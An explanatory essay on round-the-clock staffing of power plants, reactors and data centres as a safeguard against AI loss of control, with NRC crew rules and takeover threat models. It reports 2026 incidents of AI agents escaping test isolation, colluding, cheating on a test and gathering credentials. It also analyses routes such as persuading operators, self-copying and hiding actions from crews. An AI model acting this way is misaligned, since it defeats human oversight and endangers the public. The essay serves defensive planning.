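# Staffing critical facilities around the clock as a safeguard against autonomous AI systems

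## What continuous staffing is and what the people on duty are for

Continuous staffing means keeping qualified people with authority to act on duty at a facility, or in its control room, at every hour. It is common at critical facilities, which are sites whose loss or misuse would endanger many people, such as power plants, grid control centres, waterworks, large data centres and weapons sites. An older term is manning, and the Arizona Emergency Information Network's glossary entry *Control Room* still describes a nuclear plant's control room as "continuously manned". The people on duty are usually there to deal with breakdowns, accidents and changes in demand. Continuous staffing is also of newer interest because AI systems can now take actions on computers by themselves, and a person on site who can close a valve or open a breaker might stop or slow a system that acts against human control.

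Drax, the company that runs a very large British power station, described an ordinary night there some years ago. The night crew took over at 8pm. About 650 people worked on the site by day, but at night there could be as few as 50 or 60: operators, maintenance staff, security guards, and the teams who took in deliveries of biomass. Around 10pm, as demand fell, the crew shut down generating units that weren't needed, and towards morning they got them ready for when people woke up and turned on their kettles. Even in a unit that was off, the turbine, hydraulic pumps and lubrication systems kept running, so something could always break. Every hour, unit controllers called the operators who were out on the plant. The crew left non-urgent repairs to the day team. The generation manager, Simon Acaster, thought the biggest challenge of the night was keeping everybody focused.

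Automatic controllers do most of the second-by-second work during a shift, keeping pressures, temperatures and flows near their set values and raising an alarm when a reading strays. People decide what the plant should be doing, deal with whatever the controllers cannot, and inspect equipment in person. The work is more about planning at Great Britain's national electricity control centre, where engineers forecast demand and schedule generation around the clock, according to *What does a day in the ENCC look like?*, a short account by NESO, the system operator.

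The minimum crew for a single nuclear reactor at power is seven people, according to *Conduct of Operations*, a set of training slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Two are senior reactor operators, one of whom has to be in the control room, and two are reactor operators, one of whom stays at the controls. A technical advisor has to be within ten minutes of the room. Two floor operators, who hold no reactor licence, work the equipment outside it. Each of these positions is a post, meaning that someone has to fill it at all hours, but it doesn't have to be the same person.

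### From valves to business networks

The crew watches over operational technology (OT), the computers, controllers and sensors that run physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, counts building automation and physical access control systems as OT alongside industrial controls, so a data centre also has plenty of OT.

Engineers often describe a site with the Purdue Model, which sorts devices and networks into levels by their distance from the physical process. In December 2025 the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. The table summarizes which kinds of AI the document places at each level.

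| Level | What is there | AI in use or in prospect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for models higher up |
| 1 | Local controllers, each regulating one process | Small predictive models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operators' screens for one process or line | Models that look for early signs of faults and alert operators |
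| 3 | Site-wide monitoring and records | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Large language models and AI agents for office work, data analysis and cyber defence |

Large language models are the technology behind chatbots, and agents are programs that take actions. The agencies place both mostly at the top, where they often work on data that the site has exported from its OT network. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

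Generative AI is moving closer to the control of physical equipment, though it is hard to say how much closer. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reviewed US government reports and other literature and found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology (OT). Since then, California's grid operator has added generative and agentic AI to the system it uses to manage outages, according to *Here, at last*, a DISTRIBUTECH conference programme. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an agent that runs the analysis tools in a grid control room and briefs the operators. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents an assistant from a US laboratory that helps operators with alarms. Denmark's grid operator, Energinet, has several thousand agents in production, according to Gartner, but that figure covers the whole organisation and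 is no evidence that agents control the Danish grid. Most of these accounts come from people with something to promote. Verdantix's *Market Insight* judges that utilities are quickly adopting AI as an aid, but that its use for autonomous real-time control remains limited.

Even an AI assistant that only advises affects a crew, because it comes between them and the plant's data. An operator who reads an AI's briefing instead of the alarm list sees only the alarms that the briefing includes. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that some OT devices now also have AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise owners to require vendors to disclose such features, and to settle in the contract when the operator can switch them off.

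### In the loop, on the loop, or only in the building

A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) treat this as the crucial distinction for critical infrastructure and add an arrangement on either side of it. At one end, no person takes part in routine operation, which suits jobs such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds. At the other, people set the goals and limits in advance and make the strategic decisions in a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen would require human approval for restoring service or reconfiguring a network, but only supervision during steady running. A single facility may use all four arrangements at once for different functions, so whether it has a human in the loop depends on the action.

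Being on site does not by itself amount to either arrangement. A floor operator might be standing beside a pump at three in the morning when an automated system starts it without the operator's approval. The operator may not know whether the pump should be running. To intervene, the operator would need a way to find out that something is wrong, the authority to act without first waking a manager, and a switch that works regardless of the state of the network. An operator who lacks any one of these can only watch. As Sharma and Pursiainen describe it, the EU's AI Act similarly requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have competence, training and authority.

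Problems can also escalate before operators become aware of them, so CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control. They recommend replacing supervision with human approval at chosen points. A safety threshold or a reading from a separate sensor determines when a person has to step in.

### Four jobs for the crew

If an autonomous system misbehaves, the people on duty could notice that something is wrong, refuse to carry out a step, stop equipment by hand, and restore service afterwards. Crews already do all of this when pumps fail or colleagues make mistakes, and their routines give a fair idea of what each task requires.

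Operators usually notice trouble because an alarm sounds. In the NRC's routine for an unexpected alarm, the operator silences it, tells the unit supervisor, takes any immediate action required, checks that no other alarm came in at the same time, acknowledges the alarm, and then follows the written procedure for it. This routine only works if the alarm sounds, and where an AI system filters or summarises alarms, a fault in that system can hide the trouble from everyone on duty. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore want staff to practise checking AI output by other means, including vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. They also want logs to record the AI under its own identity, so that an investigator can tell its actions from those of a person or an ordinary machine.

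Staff can refuse an instruction only if some step cannot go ahead without them. Nuclear plants have many such steps. According to the NRC slides, actions that alter the chain reaction, such as moving a control rod or changing the speed of a recirculation pump, require the unit supervisor's approval and a senior operator's direct oversight. A second licensed operator should also check each action. Crews also learn to pause and get help whenever conditions change or equipment responds unexpectedly. These rules are meant to catch human error, but they would also catch some bad instructions from a machine, provided the machine cannot move the rod itself. However, the approval and oversight requirements lapse in an emergency, which may well be when a crew receives a strange instruction.

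To stop equipment by hand, a crew needs switches, valves and breakers that a person can operate without the networked control system, and someone close enough to reach them. At a nuclear plant, that means the floor operators. Stopping is seldom as simple as cutting the power. The idle units at Drax still had their oil systems running, and at a grid control centre, stopping everything means a blackout. In most places, the crew mainly needs to know how to bring the plant to a safe state and keep it there.

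Restoring service is slower work, and planners can easily forget it. The crew first has to run the facility, or shut it down safely, without the automated system. Then they have to bring the automation back in a state they trust. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask owners to establish a known good state, which helps them judge when to restore from a backup, and to include in their incident plans how to bypass or replace an AI system. They warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills this work requires. This fourth job affects the third, because a shift manager who cannot run the waterworks without the AI will hesitate to switch it off.

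### Loss of control, deliberate and accidental

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. If a system misbehaves for an hour and a technician then disconnects it, the result may be a serious incident, but it doesn't meet this definition because the technician regained control easily.

The deliberate kind of loss of control is a takeover, in which an AI system works to gain lasting power over people. Control can also be lost by accident. Systems may interact too fast for anyone to follow. Sharma and Pursiainen describe how, in tightly coupled networks, a small disruption can spread from one dependency to the next until it becomes a system-wide outage, often through electricity or telecommunications. People may also grow dependent on the AI gradually, until no employee can run the plant by hand and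 switching off the AI is no longer a realistic option. A human attacker who uses AI against a power station is a separate problem, because somebody still controls the AI, though the crew might see much the same thing on their screens.

People on duty at night would struggle to tell an accidental runaway interaction between two controllers from an AI system working against people, and they would respond to both in the same way at first. Their safeguards are more reliable against the accident, because nothing conceals it and an independent thermometer will show it. An AI system working against people has reason to hide the problem from the crew or persuade them that all is well. A crew's good record against accidents is therefore only partial evidence that it could cope with a takeover.

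### The incidents of 2026

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 provided concrete support for these worries. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the more serious case. During internal cybersecurity tests in July, models belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Agents that should have worked separately had found ways to exchange messages and divide up the work without any person directing them to do so. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

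The news led Anthropic, a rival developer, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs. In each, one of Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The test environment was online by mistake, although the instructions told the model it was offline. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, but the newest one stopped. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

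The European Commission asked both companies for details in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against them in December or January, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

Neither case was a full loss of control, because the companies ended the runs and regained control of their systems. Neither looks like an attempted takeover. Anthropic saw no model pursuing a goal of its own, and OpenAI traces its incident largely to agents trying to cheat on a test, although some drifted from their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials for the group. Neither company reported damage to physical equipment. Still, the OpenAI agents got past a barrier that the company's engineers had tested and validated, which is reason enough for a facility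 not to rely only on such barriers.

The OpenAI case also shows that a breach can happen even after staff notice warning signs. An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of this, and the tests resumed. The breach of Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI has since connected its monitoring to automatic alerts that page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This on-call arrangement falls short of continuous staffing because the person paged may be asleep. For severe cases, OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns that happen without human action, and it wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents.

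## How people on site could stop or slow an AI takeover

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked entirely over networks. To gain lasting power over people, an AI system would also have to keep itself running, and for now people look after the power stations, data centres and factories that it depends on. The case for continuous staffing as a safeguard against takeover starts from this dependence. It holds that people can control this infrastructure by means that no network message can override. An AI system that tries to seize it therefore has to get people to act, and they may refuse or tell someone.

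If all four steps hold at a site, its crew makes a takeover slower and more likely to be detected, but not impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step in such a sequence needs its own evidence, and that blocking one path to catastrophe may leave others open.

### What an AI system runs on

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) names five "survival dependencies": data centres, networks, power, production and autonomous robots. An AI system would need all five to operate at global scale, but it might survive in one region with only some of them. People who can cut the power or the network in enough places could therefore stop a system from operating worldwide, even if copies kept running somewhere.

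All of these measures also hurt people, so Gruetzemacher ranks them by how much damage they do. The mildest disrupt a single data centre at most. More severe ones shut down whole computing clusters, break up networks or disable robots. The most severe is an emergency shutdown of power and production over wide areas, which would interrupt medicine, food and water for perhaps billions of people.

The crew of a data centre could reasonably isolate its own machines without asking a minister. The most senior political leaders would have to decide on a wide blackout, and power station crews would only carry it out. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at RAND, an American think tank, that rehearsed a decision of that size. In four runs, participants played senior US security officials who had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue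 AI agents.

An order to cut the power only helps if it reaches the staff who would carry it out. Gruetzemacher suggests that staff may need a protocol for cutting the power when nobody can reach them or give them instructions. Such a protocol would be risky, because anyone who could cut the phone lines could then cause a blackout.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response and no consensus on the best warning signs. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. A shift manager who can reach a breaker but has no rule for when to open it will probably call someone before acting.

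An automatic device often handles an accidental loss of control better than a person does. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that trip by themselves at a set threshold, much as nuclear reactors shut down rapidly and stock exchanges halt trading. If the breaker fails, the equipment should disconnect. People investigate afterwards and reset the breaker. They have more to do in a deliberate takeover, because the adversary adapts and each measure has to stay in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone.

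### A switch the network cannot reach

Gruetzemacher proposes that all large-scale energy generation and distribution facilities keep a rapid physical shutdown that is under human control and cannot be bypassed by cyber means alone. Restarting after a shutdown should require two people, each of whom proves their identity physically and by more than one method.

A shutdown button on an operator's screen would fail this test, because the command travels through the same network that an intruder might control. A breaker a floor operator opens by hand would pass if no software can close it again. The test does not require anyone to be there at night, but a hand control at an empty site does nothing until somebody drives out to it. That delay is the main reason to combine hand controls with continuous staffing.

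The restart rule guards against restoring power and networks too soon after a successful shutdown. If the AI system still exists somewhere, restoring them gives it back everything it lost. Managers will be under great pressure to restore power quickly, and one who is tired or deceived might give in, so the rule requires a colleague to agree as well.

Gruetzemacher offers the condition as an example that experts still need to refine, and thinks it is unclear which organisation could manage that work. The purpose is to turn scenarios where regaining control is impossible into ones where it is extremely costly. A hand-operated breaker can plausibly serve this modest aim.

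The crew's controls are worth much less if the AI system has the same powers as the crew. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a playbook from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore concentrate on what surrounds a system:

- its deployment context, meaning what it is for and where it runs
- its affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world
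- its permissions, meaning what it has authority to do with them

One proposal is to treat critical infrastructure as a high-stakes context and give AI systems there only the tools and permissions their tasks require. Its proponents also expect that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. At a waterworks, a model that forecasts demand does not need to open valves. If it cannot open them, an operator has to, which keeps a human in the loop.

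For the playbook, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios of loss of control. They scored each for severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). They call the mildest events "deviations". "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. A crew mostly affects persistence. It can cut short an event that would otherwise run for days, but it can do little about damage done in seconds.

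### Why people are an awkward route for an attacker

With the network route closed, an AI system would have to act through people. Vermeer and Heitzenrater think this would be harder than many people assume. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* summarises their 2025 RAND report, which hypothesises that reliable safeguards are feasible even against artificial superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human intellect). Such a system would still have to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics, so engineers can base safeguards on those limits. Vermeer and Heitzenrater do not claim that a perfect defence is possible.

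Their illustration involves two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. AIvan's assumed abilities grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics. Alice and Bob respond by adding layers. They move their keys offline, put up shielding against stray signals, and adopt ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, which is a truly random key as long as the message that they use once and then destroy. An eavesdropper who captures the encrypted text learns nothing about the content, because every message of that length remains as likely as it was before:

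P(message | encrypted text) = P(message)

More intelligence doesn't help here, since the text contains nothing to work out. The earlier layers are less absolute, but each one uses up AIvan's time, computing power or energy and gives the defenders more chances to notice.

AIvan could still try to talk Bob into handing over the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that an AI system can never be sure of persuading someone and risks detection by trying. They would make persuasion harder with shared authorisation, in which several people have to approve a step, or with a scheme that splits a secret so that nobody holds enough of it alone. The two-person rule is the simplest version. If an AI system had an even chance of persuading each of three people, and they decided independently, it would persuade all three only one time in eight. The other seven times, at least one person would refuse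 and could raise the alarm.

That calculation depends heavily on the three people deciding independently. If Alice is Bob's supervisor, persuading Alice may be enough. If all three read the same AI system's briefing before they decide, one false briefing could defeat the whole arrangement.

Unlike Alice and Bob, who protect a secret, a plant's crew protects an action. The nearest equivalent to a one-time pad in a switchyard is a breaker with no motor and no data connection. An AI cannot move the breaker by calculation, so it would have to persuade a person to do it. The hypothesis therefore applies fairly well to a staffed plant, but it has yet to be formalised and tested.

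### Safeguards that people have already beaten

Human attackers have already defeated much of what the hypothesis relies on. The Stuxnet computer worm crossed an air gap, the physical separation of a network from the internet. A person can carry information out of a shielded room, and the best cipher fails when somebody gives away the key. More than a decade ago, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky role-played a confined superintelligence trying to talk a gatekeeper into letting it out, and he often succeeded. It seems odd to expect measures that failed against people to hold against something much more capable.

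These examples are consistent with Vermeer and Heitzenrater's claim, which is only that layers of defence make an attack harder and slower. The gatekeepers won some of the role-plays, and each had to hold out alone, whereas an operator in a control room can consult a colleague. Still, the objection is right that no single layer deserves much trust, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

A harder problem is that no government could keep alert crews at every place where something dangerous might happen. Nuclear-armed states hold more than 12,000 warheads, and an attacker could also turn chemical plants, waterworks, food supplies and growing fleets of self-driving cars against people. An AI system might not have to seize most of these, because it could do terrible harm with one weapon and frighten everyone else into submission.

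Continuous staffing is much better suited to preserving people's ability to switch an AI system off than to preventing every catastrophe. Preventing every catastrophe would require crews to keep control of nearly every dangerous site. To be able to switch a system off, people need to control only enough of the infrastructure it runs on, which is a far shorter list of sites. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) reports, citing Apollo's work, that loss-of-control scenarios cluster around leading AI laboratories, the military and critical infrastructure, which suggests starting there.

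There may also be too little time to put safeguards in place. Engineers have to keep reassessing security as attackers improve, and a thorough programme could take years, while AI might advance much faster. Many political leaders don't believe the danger exists, so they may never start. Staffing answers this problem better than most safeguards do, since many facilities already have crews and switches, and keeping them takes less time than inventing something new. It is a weaker answer once an incident has begun. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, describes a gap in speed that leaves windows in which an AI system's actions may be unobserved or irreversible. Crews will often miss the start of an incident, though they may still be able to end it.

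### Routes that pass no staffed site

Staff at critical facilities would have more chances to notice some AI attacks than others. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, Michael Vermeer describes how his RAND team examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. The team thought nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, even if an AI system launched all of them. It considered designed pathogens a plausible threat, though the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Heating the planet beyond survival would take a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases. People in chemical plants would have many chances to notice production on that scale, but not to notice an engineered pathogen, which need never come near a control room.

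Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to carry on without human support. Continuous staffing bears directly on control of physical systems and on human help. Takeover would require less than extinction, however, because an AI system could hold lasting power over people while keeping many of them alive to work for it.

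Other attacks are purely digital. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions an OpenAI agent that got into the data portal of Australia's universal healthcare system. A crew in a power station could not have seen or stopped this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a person might also instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI, but that it is highly uncertain how common such motives are.

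Staffing does not close any of these routes, and governments would need other measures for them. Gruetzemacher suggests monitoring bioengineering equipment. Crews could still respond after the first damage, even if it did not involve a power station, because the AI system would still need electricity and they could cut off the supply. But they would have to know what was happening and be well enough to come to work, and a pandemic could keep them away.

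### Copies on ordinary devices

Shutting down one data centre may achieve very little. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across many data centres, and that a rogue system could copy itself to every server it had access to. Stopping it might then require shutting down large parts of the internet.

Gruetzemacher considers a harder case, in which a system hides parts of itself on consumers' devices before anyone contains it and returns when the restrictions ease. No on-site crew guards those devices. The shutdown would still have helped, because a copy scattered this way would run slowly and would have lost its data centres. Staff could then restart computers in a diagnostic mode and keep them isolated until they had checked them.

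Removing the hidden copies is harder. Gruetzemacher discusses Vermeer's proposal for a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and destroy the rogue one, but it would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. The surest methods are to leave the networks disconnected indefinitely or to replace the equipment, and Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do either unless the damage were already close to existential. Continuous staffing mostly gives people more time to respond to an AI that has spread across many machines.

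### Robots in place of the crew

This argument depends on AI still needing people, which may change. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could maintain and expand itself if every human died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do this within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

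Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their control software than by their bodies, and AI software is improving quickly. Lee points to hands that lack a human sense of touch, motors that wear out, and the cost of repairs. He expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest. Those people would be spread all over the world, since a mine in Chile, for example, would still need someone on site.

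Cotra guesses that AI still needs tens of millions of people today. An attacker attempting a takeover could hardly coerce or recruit that many unnoticed. Once AI needs only thousands or hundreds, Cotra argues, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern. Lee doubts that the number will fall so low before robots can do nearly everything, but he agrees that an AI system could direct unskilled people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before it could manage without them.

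Staffing therefore offers protection only for a limited time, and nobody knows how long. Gruetzemacher proposes extending it by making robots depend on people. Each robot would stop working unless it regularly received a cryptographic authorisation from infrastructure under human control, and its hardware or firmware would enforce this. A facility that replaces its floor operators with robots would need a similar safeguard, because otherwise an AI system controlling the robots could also operate the manual controls meant to stop it.

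### Would a crew deter an AI system?

Gruetzemacher also claims that these preparations might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, because having to plan around well-defended facilities and credible shutdowns would make the outcome more uncertain. This applies only to deliberate takeovers, since accidents cannot be deterred.

The defences would deter an AI system only if it knew about them, believed that people would use them, and expected to do better by cooperating than by taking the risk. It might doubt that people would use them, because a national blackout would plainly be catastrophic, and a threat that would ruin the people who make it is not very convincing. Gruetzemacher proposes preparing society to survive a blackout, with secure food supplies and backup power, so that leaders might really order one. By this reasoning, night crews at power stations are a stronger deterrent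 if hospitals have backup generators.

A system that expects its developers to replace it soon has less to lose, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that it might take significant risks. Developers replace their models often. The defences might also encourage a system to wait. If a facility's owners plan to automate the night shift in three years, a system that can wait that long has no reason to confront the crew now.

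The essay *Option control* distinguishes between restricting an AI system's paths to a successful takeover and shaping its incentives in other ways. The claim that on-site staff deter AI systems combines the two. Both approaches get harder as systems become more capable, because a superintelligence could find strategies that people had not thought of, and people cannot inspect it to check what it believes or wants. If no available option gave the system more than a trivial chance of success, its motives would no longer matter for preventing takeover. A hand-operated breaker helps restrict those options whether or not it deters the system. It therefore makes sense to plan a crew around what they can physically prevent, and to treat any deterrence as an extra benefit that nobody can measure.

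### When the workers go

Humans could also lose control slowly, without any attack for a crew to notice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Voting and consumer choice give people visible influence, but people also have less visible influence because rulers and owners depend on human labour and have to keep those who supply it at least somewhat willing.

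Security forces are the clearest example Kulveit and colleagues give of how a government's dependence on people restrains it. A government can't mistreat its soldiers and police too badly, or the communities they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse orders. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus. If AI systems take over those jobs, both restraints weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and can ignore them more easily.

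Crews at critical facilities have a small amount of power because they can refuse to cooperate. A ruler who wants to cut off a rebellious city's electricity needs somebody to open the breakers, and an owner who wants to ignore a safety limit needs an operator to go along with it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the related argument that a small group could use AI to seize power because it would no longer need so many people to cooperate. A comment on the essay adds that the leaders of such a coup would have to trust their AI systems and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check, which might also give the AI a chance to take over.

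Human oversight can erode without anyone planning it, because a company that keeps close oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state may fear falling behind its rivals. Stix and colleagues expect such pressures to lead eventually to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. For military systems, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might counter these pressures by insisting that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. Removing the crew to cut costs would then break an agreement.

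One reason for doubt is that scenarios like the one from Kulveit and colleagues assume uninterrupted technological progress, as the critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes. Human labour has also been an unreliable check. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people have taken part in atrocities, including genocide, under systems that depended on them. Finally, the crews of critical facilities are a tiny part of the workforce, so keeping a night crew like the one at Drax would do almost nothing to preserve the bargaining power of workers in general.

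Many people depend on the work of a critical facility's crew, so a refusal by the crew has more effect than its size suggests. This is true only if the crew can actually refuse. *SoK* distinguishes nominal authority from effective control, and a crew that approves whatever appears on the screen has only nominal authority. An employer no longer needs the crew's consent if the plant would run just as well without them.

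### What staffing does to each route

The table assumes that the crew has working manual controls, independent information and the authority to act. Without these, the crew could do nothing in most of the cases listed.

| Takeover route | Effect of continuous staffing | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack on a facility's equipment | Blocks some actions, delays others | Whether hand controls override the network, and whether the damage takes longer than the crew's response |
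| Persuading or deceiving one person on duty | Delays, may reveal | Whether dangerous steps need a second person |
| Persuading several people who must act together | Delays, often reveals | Whether they judge independently |
| Copying across many data centres | Delays | Whether crews at enough sites act together |
| Hiding on consumer devices | Nothing at first, delays a return | Whether staff restore computers and networks in stages |
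| Purely digital attack on other organisations | Nothing | |
| Engineered pathogen | Nothing | |
| Coup by a small group using AI | Delays, may reveal | Whether the group needs the crew's cooperation |
| Replacing workers with robots | Delays | How long the facility still needs people |
| Gradual dependence on AI | Delays | Whether the crew can still run the plant, and can still refuse |

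## What the rules require, and where they now allow fewer people

A crew can refuse an order or open a breaker only if it is there, and many critical facilities have a crew at night because a regulator requires one. A rule may require that people be present, that a person approve an action, or only that a person or machine be able to intervene. A facility can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others, and this happens more often as regulators let owners run plants with fewer people.

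US nuclear law imposes all of these duties. *Facility licensee requirements*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations that applies to newer reactor designs, requires a licensed person to be present while workers alter the reactor core, such as by loading fuel. That person must supervise the work directly and have no other duties at the time. In an emergency, the section allows a company to depart from its licence if this is immediately needed to protect the public, but a senior operator or someone equivalent must approve the step first.

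In load following, a plant changes its output automatically in response to outside signals, and something must be able to immediately refuse a demand that could challenge safe operation. The regulation allows this to be a licensed operator, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system with especially cautious limits. The choice matters because an AI system that had taken over a grid's dispatch software might send harmful demands to a plant. A protection device with fixed limits could well be harder to fool than a tired operator, but a networked control system might also be under the intruder's control.

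### The minimum crew at a large reactor

The main American rule requiring people to be present, Section 50.54(m) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the minimum number of licensed operators on each shift at a conventional nuclear plant. Senior operators are licensed to direct other operators as well as to work the controls.

| Reactors running | Site with one reactor | Two reactors, shared control room | Two reactors, separate control rooms |
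|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 senior operator, 1 operator | 1 senior operator, 2 operators | 1 senior operator, 2 operators |
| One | 2 senior operators, 2 operators | 2 senior operators, 3 operators | 2 senior operators, 3 operators |
| Two | | 2 senior operators, 3 operators | 3 senior operators, 4 operators |

A shut-down reactor still needs licensed operators because its fuel keeps giving off heat. The table leaves out floor operators, guards and maintenance staff, who come under other requirements, so the full night crew is considerably larger.

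The NRC adopted these numbers after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Before that, it required an operator at the controls while a reactor was running, but the senior operator could be on call somewhere else, according to the NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2022). The rule of July 1983, which drew on several studies by the NRC, the industry and others, set a minimum for both kinds of licensed operator and required them to be on shift around the clock, so that a plant would have enough of them for an emergency as well as for routine running. In effect, the regulators had concluded that having a senior operator on call was not enough. OpenAI's arrangement for paging engineers about severe alerts resembles the older rule more than the newer one.

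The table's staffing numbers suit large water-cooled reactors. The NRC staff acknowledge that the numbers could be too high or too low for other designs, and companies have long been able to apply for an exemption. But the table still applies to most of the industry. The United States has 94 large reactors, according to Kaufman's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules*.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to rewrite many of the rules for these plants. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* does not mention a smaller minimum crew among the major measures it describes. One measure would let renewed licences run for up to 40 years instead of 20. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to have a final rule before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If the minimum crew requirement survives, people will probably staff the control rooms of large American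 reactors for decades.

### A staffing plan in place of a number

A company that wants to build a new kind of reactor can now choose to follow Part 53, a different set of rules. The NRC finalised it in March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April. Industry slides hosted by the American Nuclear Society list reduced staffing requirements for operations and security among its features.

Part 53 divides plants into two classes, which the Code defines in *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*. An "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility" is, roughly, a plant where operators may have to act to limit the harm from an accident. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" is one whose design can limit that harm without them. A plant belongs to the first class unless the NRC has found that it meets the criteria for the second.

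For both classes, the applicant writes a staffing plan rather than meeting a fixed crew requirement, and the NRC approves the plan along with the operating licence. *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, another section of the Code, lists what the plan must contain. For an interaction-dependent plant, the applicant proposes the number of operators, their positions and their qualifications, and supports the proposal with an analysis of the work people will have to do. Every plan must also cover support work such as maintenance, radiation protection, fire brigades and security. The company must follow the approved plan until it has permanently shut down the reactor and removed the fuel.

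An engineer must be available to the shift under all conditions, in case the operators meet a situation that their procedures and training do not cover. An AI system behaving strangely would be such a situation. The engineer must have a relevant degree or a professional licence and know the plant. But the plant no longer needs a dedicated technical advisor within ten minutes of the control room. In the 2022 draft, the NRC staff told reviewers to check where the engineer would be, how fast they would respond, what plant data they could see and how they would communicate. The engineer could therefore work from another city, as long as the crew can trust the communication link.

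Self-reliant plants can use "generally licensed" reactor operators. A general licence covers everyone who holds a suitable position and meets its conditions, so the NRC does not license each person individually. The staffing plan must still show that enough of these operators will be available to monitor fuelled reactors continually, and that somebody will be responsible for the facility at all times. The operators must be able to receive plant data, send out operations and maintenance staff promptly, and carry out the emergency plan.

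Operators must also be able to shut the reactor down immediately "from their location", which the Code of Federal Regulations does not require to be at the plant. A human is therefore on the loop at every hour, but may have only a screen and a communications link to work with. Gruetzemacher proposed that nobody should be able to bypass a shutdown by cyber means alone. A remote shutdown command would not meet that standard unless the link were independent of everything an intruder might control, and the staffing rules do not require such independence. Cybersecurity comes under separate rules, so a reader needs both sets to know what the operator could still do during an attack.

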